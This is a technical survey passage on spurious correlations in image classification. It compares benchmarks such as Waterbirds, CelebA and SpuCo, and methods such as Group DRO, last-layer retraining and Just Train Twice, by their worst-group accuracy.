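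A classifier can fail on Living17 without using any spurious attribute, because what it learned about the class is too narrow. The result also depends on which subclasses the researchers hold out, so *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) adds two further selections.

### More attributes, more classes and slower shortcuts

UrbanCars, whose task is to tell urban cars from country cars, has two spurious attributes instead of one: the background and an object near the car. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that both attributes match the label in 90.25% of each class's training images and that neither does in 0.25%, or about ten images per class.

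Joshi and colleagues also built two datasets with four classes each. One of them, SpuCoAnimals, uses ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. As in Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Most small dogs appear indoors and most big dogs outdoors. In each class, the majority group is 20 times the size of the minority group.

In SpuCoSun, the label is the scene and the spurious attribute is an object in it, the reverse of the usual setup. A text-to-image model generated the objects, such as sports equipment for recreational scenes and baked goods for cultural ones. The dataset's two versions differ only in how varied the objects are. In the fast version the sports equipment is always a golf ball, while in the slow version it can also be a basketball or a tennis ball. Networks take longer to learn the more varied object, though they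 still learn it before the scene. The slow version therefore tests methods that assume a network learns the spurious attribute almost immediately.

The sizes below come mostly from Yang and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues. Approximate group sizes follow from the published proportions.

| Dataset | Source of the correlation or shift | Training images | Groups | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
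| Colored MNIST | Planted colour | 50,000 | 4 | About 3,700 (7%) |
| Waterbirds | Pasted background | 4,795 | 4 | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Already in the data | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | Selected photographs | 2,276 | 4 | 196 (8.6%) |
| ImageNet-9 backgrounds | Backgrounds swapped for testing | 183,006 | None recorded (9 classes) | – |
| NICO++ | Missing combinations | 62,657 | 360 | 0 |
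| Living17 | Unseen subclasses | 39,780 | None recorded (17 classes) | – |
| UrbanCars | Two planted attributes | 7,989 | 8 | About 10 (0.1%) |
| SpuCoAnimals | Selected photographs | 42,000 | 8 | 500 (1.2%) |
| SpuCoSun | Generated objects | 28,092 | 16 | About 35 (0.1%) |

Joshi and colleagues give 28,092 as the total number of images in SpuCoSun in one place and as the number per class in another. If it is the number per class, the smallest groups have about 140 images each.

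### Standard training fits every group and still fails

Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fine-tune a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. They also tried to keep it from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping after one epoch.

| Training | Dataset | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
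|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Full | CelebA | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| One pass | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| One pass | CelebA | 14.2% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

After full training on Waterbirds, the network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but only 60% of new images in its worst group. It had enough capacity to fit the minority images, and minimising average loss did not prevent it from doing so. The low worst-group accuracy on new images is therefore a failure of generalisation. Average accuracy hides this failure because it fell by only 2.7 points between training and test, compared with 40 points for the worst group.

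This fits the theoretical accounts in which a network classifies most images by the background and memorises the exceptions. It also limits Group DRO, which has almost nothing left to reduce once every group's training loss is close to zero.

With the strong penalty or early stopping, the network can no longer fit every training image, and it fails on those from minority groups because they contribute little to the average that standard training optimises. Average test accuracy is above 93% in all these cases, so it doesn't show on its own whether a network memorised the minority images or never fitted them.

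Joshi and colleagues got higher baselines by choosing the standard training settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They report a worst-group accuracy of 80.1% on Waterbirds, with an average of 97.8%. On CelebA the worst group reached 78.7%, but the average was only 83.4%, below the 85.1% that a classifier would get by never predicting "blond". Some of the improvement on CelebA therefore comes with considerably lower accuracy on the other groups.

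The newer datasets were harder even with this tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 56.8% on UrbanCars, 39.0% on SpuCoAnimals, 29.3% on SpuCoSun and 21.9% on the fast version of SpuCoSun. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8.3% for standard training on SpuCoAnimals, with an average accuracy of 80.3%. Differences in pretraining and tuning may explain part of the gap between 8.3% and 39.0%. Joshi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on image-caption pairs, because a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have been trained on some of the SpuCoAnimals photographs.

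### What a planted attribute can and cannot show

The Waterbirds test set resembles a randomised experiment because, within each class, the background doesn't depend on the bird. Apart from chance differences, the 642 waterbirds on land should therefore differ from the 642 on water only in their background. If a classifier is much less accurate on land, the background is the cause. The two versions of SpuCoSun allow a closer comparison, because corresponding images are identical except for the spurious object.

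Low accuracy on blond men in CelebA is a real failure, but it doesn't by itself establish that the network relied on gender. Blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length, styling or lighting, any of which could make their hair colour harder to recognise. Both the group and the blond label are rare in the dataset, which could lower accuracy too.

Planting an attribute doesn't show how common or how strong such attributes are in real data. The 95% match in Waterbirds was its makers' choice, and the MetaShift results suggest that the strength of the correlation matters a great deal. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks cover only a limited number of spurious correlations and tasks, and that methods for removing these correlations typically require knowing the attribute in advance.

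Spurious ImageNet provides more direct evidence that ordinary training data contain shortcuts. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a set of real photographs that contain a spurious feature of a class, such as a bird feeder or graffiti, but not the object the class is named after. Classifiers consistently assign the photographs to that class anyway. The set covers 100 ImageNet classes chosen for their known harmful spurious correlations, so it shows that such shortcuts exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

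Medical images also have spurious attributes, such as the rulers, ink markings, gel bubbles and hair that *Discover and Cure* lists in photographs of skin lesions. The paper deliberately strengthens the correlations between these attributes and the diagnosis in its training sets and reverses them in its test sets, so the resulting accuracies don't measure performance in a clinic.

### Known defects and later repairs

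*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that CelebA is known for noisy labels. Its rarest group, blond men, is especially vulnerable to them. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of the men without blond hair as blond, the group would include about 670 mislabelled portraits, nearly half of the 1,387 in the training set. The same errors in the test set would lower the group's measured accuracy even for a classifier that recognised hair colour perfectly. A low score on this group may therefore partly reflect annotation errors, and only relabelling the portraits can determine how much.

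Labels in Waterbirds depend on a list of species, so a mistake about one species would affect all of its photographs, about 60 on average. Copies of the dataset can also differ. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) regenerated Waterbirds with the published procedure and warns that its version may differ slightly because of different random seeds. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the choice of those birds could noticeably affect the results.

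Another defect of Waterbirds is that its images are artificial. A cut-out mallard in a bamboo forest may have unnatural edges and lighting, which could make the bird easier or harder to separate from the background than in a real photograph. Every image is a composite, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the accuracy gap between groups, but the gap may be a different size on unedited images. ImageNet-9 addresses this problem by comparing two sets of composites. SpuCoAnimals uses real photographs instead, but this means its backgrounds are not randomly assigned.

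For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) instead generated whole scenes with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to filter out unsuitable ones, leaving about 152,000 realistic pictures of dog breeds. They considered some older benchmarks saturated and wanted a harder test. One version pairs each breed with a single background in training, such as corgis with forests, and changes the pairs for testing. Another links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds, which older benchmarks did not do. Generating the whole picture avoids cut-out edges and keeps control over the background, but any systematic flaws in the generator's pictures end up in both the training and the test data.

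## Training experiments: methods meant to raise worst-group accuracy

A network trained in the standard way can fit the training images from every group but fail on new images from the rare groups. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss or the mix of training images, or by retraining only the network's last layer. The methods differ most in the group labels they need. Group DRO needs a label for every training image, last-layer retraining needs labels for a smaller held-out set, and Just Train Twice needs them only to choose its settings. A few methods use none. This difference matters in practice because someone has to know the spurious attribute and then annotate images for it, and CelebA's training set alone has 162,770 portraits.

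### Group DRO

The largest group loss, max_g L_g, which Group DRO minimises, is awkward to optimise directly, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and solve

min_θ max_q Σ q_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters. In its usual form, the algorithm does the following with each batch of images:

1. Compute the average loss of each group.
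2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change θ by one gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and the groups have the losses below. The last column shows the weights after ten steps if the losses stay the same.

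| Group | Loss | Multiplier | Weight after one step | Weight after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 1.083 | 0.249 | 0.184 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.281 | 0.612 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 1.030 | 0.237 | 0.112 |

In standard training, waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. Here their weight reaches 61% after ten steps, so the gradient updates mostly reduce their loss. As that loss falls towards those of the other groups, their weight stops growing.

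Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of the gradual version shrinks at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

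### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, but these losses differ little once a network has memorised the minority images. If every group's loss is below 0.01, one weight update with step size η = 0.1 changes the ratio between two groups' weights by at most 0.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore trained models using Group DRO with either a strong ℓ2 penalty on large weights or a single pass through the data, as they had with standard training. The penalty's coefficient was 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001. The table shows worst-group test accuracy under these settings, and under the settings with the highest worst-group validation accuracy in each of two searches.

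| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best in search by Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Best in search by Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |

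With the strong penalty, standard training fits the minority groups poorly, while Group DRO keeps 97.5% training accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of Group DRO's worst-group accuracy carries over to new images.

The gap between 84.6% and 21.3% on Waterbirds nevertheless exaggerates the benefit of Group DRO, because the strong penalty makes standard training much worse than its usual 60.0%. When each method has its best settings, the gap is 28 points in the search by Sagawa and colleagues and under 2 points in the search by Idrissi and colleagues, who also varied the learning rate and batch size. On CelebA, the gap shrinks from 49 points with the strong penalty to 41 in the first search and 7 in the second. Much of the apparent benefit of Group DRO on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from comparing it with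 poorly tuned standard training.

Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalise worse. The gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, which worked best on the validation set, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training reduces the smaller group's loss further. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points. A larger C overcompensated, improving accuracy on the small groups but lowering it on the large ones.

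Training with imperfectly specified groups can still raise worst-group accuracy. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with the related attribute "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that weren't spurious, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with the label, these five attributes defined 64 groups. Training with them gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. Lipstick closely tracks gender in celebrity portraits, so this is a fairly mild test of misspecified groups.

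### Subsampling and reweighting

Reweighting and subsampling are simpler ways to use group labels when they are available. Reweighting draws images from each group equally often, and subsampling discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. Neither method adapts to the losses during training.

Fixed weights can't always reproduce the Group DRO solution. Suppose there are three possible models, with losses on two examples of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. The third model has the smallest worst-case loss. With weights w and 1 − w, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the third model optimal. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for non-convex losses. For convex losses, they prove that suitable weights exist, but finding them requires solving the Group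 DRO problem.

It is less clear that this matters for photographs. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4% | 79.9% |
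| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The three methods that use group labels in training don't differ significantly on either dataset. This is surprising for subsampling, which keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the images that subsampling discards. On a language task where a small proportion of sentences contained the spurious words, Group DRO was 8.4 points better than any other method. They suggest that simple balancing may work only when the spurious correlation covers most of the data.

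Subsampling is also less sensitive to regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy across two image and two text datasets fell by 12 points with group reweighting and 10.3 with Group DRO, but only 1.5 with group subsampling. This agrees with the theory that reweighting has little effect once a model fits all its training data.

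In their later study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues saw the same contrast on CelebA. A large network trained on the subsampled data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, while a small network trained with reweighting reached 74.4%. The two networks had almost equal average accuracies, at 88.9% and 88.7% respectively.

Early stopping makes reweighting a little like subsampling, because training ends before some images have been drawn. The best run with reweighted groups on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. If each pass draws 4,795 images, the network has seen about 3,600 draws from each group by then. Each waterbird on land has appeared about 64 times on average, while over a third of the landbirds on land haven't appeared.

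### Retraining only the last layer

A network such as ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and a final linear layer combines them into a score for each label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the features from standard training and replaced only the final layer, fitting a new one by logistic regression on a group-balanced set of held-out images. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

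The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images, far fewer than the number of features. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune. They chose it using half of the labelled validation set, then refitted on the whole set.

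Retraining the last layer on validation images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, compared with published figures of 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. The Waterbirds comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining, because the validation set has more than twice as many images of waterbirds on land as the training set, which has 56, and Group DRO uses the validation set only for tuning. On CelebA, where the validation set has far fewer minority images than the training set, the two methods perform about equally well. Retraining the layer on the training images worked less well. One likely reason is that the network has already memorised those images, so its features separate them better than new ones.

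This success suggests that the network had learned to recognise birds even when it relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
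| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never trained on birds with mismatched backgrounds, yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether methods such as Group DRO learn better features than standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with Group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After the same retraining of the last layer, it was 90% for the Group DRO network and 91.1% for the standard one. Across their image and text datasets, no specialised method beat standard training by more than 1 to 2 points once the last layer had been retrained. Group DRO therefore seems to help mainly by changing how the last layer weights the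 features.

The choice of network and pretraining data mattered more than the training method. Networks with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. Strong regularisation didn't noticeably improve the features on most benchmarks. With ConvNeXt, a more recent network, standard training followed by last-layer retraining reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

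### When the last layer is not enough

All the Waterbirds networks above were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many images of birds, so some of the features that last-layer retraining relies on may come from that pretraining.

Kirichenko and colleagues addressed this with collages like those of Shah and colleagues. One half of each collage was a simple handwritten digit, and the other was a harder image that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label 95% or 99% of the time, a linear classifier could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always agreed, the classifier could still recover the harder feature if the other half was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The method can therefore fail when the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the core feature.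 This fits the theory of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which a shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature at all.

A second limit of last-layer retraining is that it increased an ImageNet classifier's reliance on shape much less than training the whole network did. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on stylised images, which keep the shapes of objects but not their textures. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the classifier's share of predictions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the stylised images raised it to 81.4%.

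*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines individual features in a classifier of skin lesions. In its training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch on the skin nearby and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer could keep features that responded only to the lesion and drop those that responded only to the patch. But some features responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and a linear layer has to keep or drop such a feature as a whole. The evidence comes from maps of where each feature is most active, and Le and colleagues concede that these maps may be inaccurate.

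### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to raise worst-group accuracy without labelling groups in the training set. They first trained a network for a limited number of epochs and recorded which training images it misclassified. They then trained a second network on the same data, with each misclassified image repeated λ times. They assumed that a briefly trained network relies on the spurious attribute, so its errors should be mostly images from minority groups.

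On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which implies that it held about 257 images. The published rates for the other groups imply that over half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, a majority group whose label is rare. On CelebA, about three quarters of the images in the error set showed blond women. The first network therefore finds images with a rare label at least as much as images with a rare pairing of label and attribute. Both kinds of image matter, because removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one from the same group gave 86.0%, so the choice of images within each group hardly matters.

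Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 or 20 epochs from the second network's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to between 72% and 77%. CVaR DRO, a related method, has the same weakness because it minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of images with the highest loss, and that set changes constantly during training. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA.

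Just Train Twice reached worst-group accuracies of 86.7% and 81.1%, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for standard training. But Liu and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, the results were very different.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
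|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

On CelebA, the criterion used to choose the method's settings changed worst-group accuracy by 40.5 points, more than the method's 33.9-point gain over standard training. These settings include the length of the first stage, the number of repetitions, the learning rate and the ℓ2 penalty. On Waterbirds, a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but shorter or longer ones worked less well. Average accuracy is a poor criterion because the best settings for the minority groups usually reduce accuracy somewhat elsewhere. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let the network memorise the images the method is meant to emphasise.

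Such a method uses no group labels in training, but somebody still has to identify the spurious attribute and label some images for it. A small number may be enough. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled portraits. If those had the same group proportions as the training set, only about nine would show blond men. Nine images give a very noisy estimate of accuracy, but that is apparently enough to reject settings that fail on most of the group.

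Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels in the validation set helped each of their methods, again averaging over two image and two text datasets. Subsampling groups, which uses group labels in training, reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.8% when they chose settings by worst-group accuracy and 68.4% when they chose them by average accuracy. Standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy reached 73.5%. In this comparison, group labels were more useful for choosing settings than for training. But a developer with a labelled validation set can also train on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend.

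### Balancing classes instead of groups

Most of the images that Just Train Twice repeats have the rarer class label, so balancing the classes might achieve much of the same effect. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting classes was slightly better than Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and 7 points better on CelebA, although the CelebA figure for Just Train Twice varied widely between runs. Neither method needs group labels in training, but class balancing takes only one training run.

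LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of class balancing depends on how it is done. They fine-tuned whole pretrained networks without early stopping, for about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA. When they drew images of the rarer class more often or gave them more weight in the loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. They believe the cause is overfitting to the blond men. CelebA has 5.71 non-blond portraits for each blond one, so balanced sampling repeats each of the 1,387 portraits of blond men 5.71 times as often as each non-blond portrait. Well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing when to stop may require group labels.

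Discarding images from the larger class avoids this repetition. It helped on CelebA, where all the blond men stay in the training set and their share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. It hurt on Waterbirds, where cutting the larger class, landbirds, to the size of the smaller one reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Idrissi and colleagues had also found that subsampling classes lowered accuracy on Waterbirds, and they advised against it in general. LaBonte and colleagues show that it can work as long as the larger class has no small minority group of its own. But checking that condition requires some knowledge of the groups.

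LaBonte and colleagues compromised by discarding some of the larger class and balancing the rest by sampling. On Waterbirds this beat the other balancing methods, but on CelebA discarding alone was still better. They also found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. This qualifies the favourable results for larger models that Pham and colleagues got without balancing the classes.

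### Inferring the missing group labels

Some methods estimate group labels and use them as if they were real. Le and colleagues describe one that clusters the network's features and runs Group DRO on the clusters. In their summary, methods that infer groups improve worst-group accuracy, but less than methods with explicit labels do. The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues explains part of the difficulty, which is that clusters can show that some images look different but not which difference is spurious.

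Kirichenko and colleagues include in their comparison two methods that use true attribute labels only for the validation images. Spread Spurious Attribute uses these images to learn to predict the attribute, then labels the training images. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, close to Group DRO, using the same validation labels for training and tuning. Correct-n-Contrast detects likely minority images from a first network's errors, as Just Train Twice does, then trains a second network to give similar features to images that share a label but differ in the attribute. It reached 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, using validation labels only for tuning.

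Liu and colleagues mention work that uses generative models to enlarge the minority groups with synthetic images, but this method requires group labels in training.

### Generative classifiers

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) used no group labels in training or validation. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the likelihood of the image given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule, whereas an ordinary classifier directly estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image. Because a generative classifier has to model the whole image, it must keep learning other features even when the background predicts the label.

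Li and colleagues classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They added noise to each image, had the model predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error over many repetitions. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings by class-balanced accuracy on validation data resembling the training data.

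| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1% | 32.9% | 91.9% | 42.1% |
| Class balancing | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative classifier | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is very large. Just Train Twice barely beats standard training there and does worse than it on CelebA, which again shows how much the method depends on labelled validation data. On CelebA, the generative classifier beats class balancing by only half a point, about one portrait out of 180, and its average accuracy is lower. Its 79.4% on Waterbirds is also below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got from standard training, though they used a pretrained network and chose its settings with group labels.

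The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary classifier had 26 million, but larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues suggest instead that generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a class.

Their linear example shows how this works. Each image has a core feature with mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and standard deviation σ. It also has a shortcut equal to ±B that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, models each class as a bell-shaped distribution. With unlimited data and independent features, it gives each feature the weight

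(difference between the class means) / (variance within a class)

For the core feature this is 2/σ². For the shortcut it is 1.6B/(0.36B²), or about 4.4/B. The shortcut's value is ±B, so it changes the score by about 4.4 however large B is. With σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 on average, which outweighs the shortcut. By contrast, the max-margin classifier in the theory of Puli and colleagues relies on a shortcut because it is large.

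With σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6, and the shortcut nearly cancels it on minority images. The same formula then gives a minority accuracy of about 63%, compared with 95% for a classifier that uses only the core feature. In experiments at this noise level, Li and colleagues found that the generative classifier was consistently less accurate than logistic regression, both on the minority and on average. The generative classifier's advantage therefore depends on a reliable core feature, which Waterbirds has by construction.

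Classification is also slow because the model has to process many noisy copies of the image for every possible label. Li and colleagues say it currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### What higher worst-group accuracy costs

Almost every method above lowers accuracy on the larger groups. The next table uses the figures that Kirichenko and colleagues collected, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training data.

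| Method | Group labels in validation used for | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Tuning | 88.5% / 90.9% | 88.8% / 89.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Training and tuning | 89.0% / 92.2% | 89.8% / 92.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Training and tuning | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
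| Group DRO (also uses labels in training) | Tuning | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |

The losses in average accuracy range from 2.4 to 7.3 points. On CelebA, Just Train Twice averages 88.0%, only about 3 points higher than a classifier that never predicts "blond".

Whether this is a real loss depends on the images the classifier will be used on. Le and colleagues report that, on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining lowered accuracy for landbirds on land (from 99.6% to 95.6%) and waterbirds on water (96.5% to 95.1%), but raised it for landbirds on water (86.5% to 91.3%) and waterbirds on land (72.9% to 92.6%). Weighted by the training proportions, these changes lower the average by 2.8 points. But on the test set, where half of each class has a mismatched background, average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. Retraining raises the average once more than about 29% of images have a mismatched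 background, assuming the two matched groups keep the same sizes relative to each other as in training, and so do the two mismatched groups.

When the core feature is unreliable, ignoring the spurious feature unavoidably lowers accuracy on the matched groups. In the two-cue model, where the bird's outline is right 90% of the time, ignoring the background lowers that accuracy from 100% to 90%. The added errors fall on images whose core feature is hardest to read, such as those of a distant or blurred bird. If such images are more common in one group of patients or photographs than in another, removing the spurious feature could widen the accuracy gap between those groups while narrowing the gap it was meant to close.

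The skin-lesion experiment by Le and colleagues has an unexpected loser.

| Group | Standard training | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they track the group that was worst at the start. By the usual definition, it rose only to 77.7%, because the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch. Given the size of the test groups, the retrained classifier found about 92% of malignant lesions, up from 65%, but only about two thirds of its "malignant" labels were correct, down from about 87%. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show this tradeoff, which may well be a good one in cancer screening.

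The patch is also unlikely to have caused the original failure. If the network had relied heavily on patches to predict "benign", it should have been less accurate on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but its accuracy on the two groups was almost the same. Class imbalance seems a more likely cause, since only about 12% of the training images showed malignant lesions. Fitting the new layer on balanced data would correct for this by making the classifier predict "malignant" more often.

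The 98.6% accuracy on malignant lesions with patches needs similar caution. No such images existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant lesions. They did this in both the validation and the test set, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting.

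## Large comparisons of methods and of the benchmarks themselves

Most of the results above come from papers that introduce a method, and tuning alone can change a baseline by 20 points, as it did for standard training on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues therefore compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with the same tuning budget, in the SubpopBench benchmark. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the best one on the validation set and reran it with three random seeds. Altogether they trained more than 10,000 models. Nine of the datasets contain images, including three sets of chest X-rays, and the other three contain text.

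### Where the methods helped

The main results assume that neither the training data nor the validation data has attribute labels. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so "Group DRO" here minimises the loss of the worst class. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the task is to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. Classifier retraining trains a network normally and then refits its classifier on class-balanced data.

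| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ImageNet backgrounds | Living17 | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 13.7% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 26.4% | 52.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% | 77.0% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO, on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 76.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
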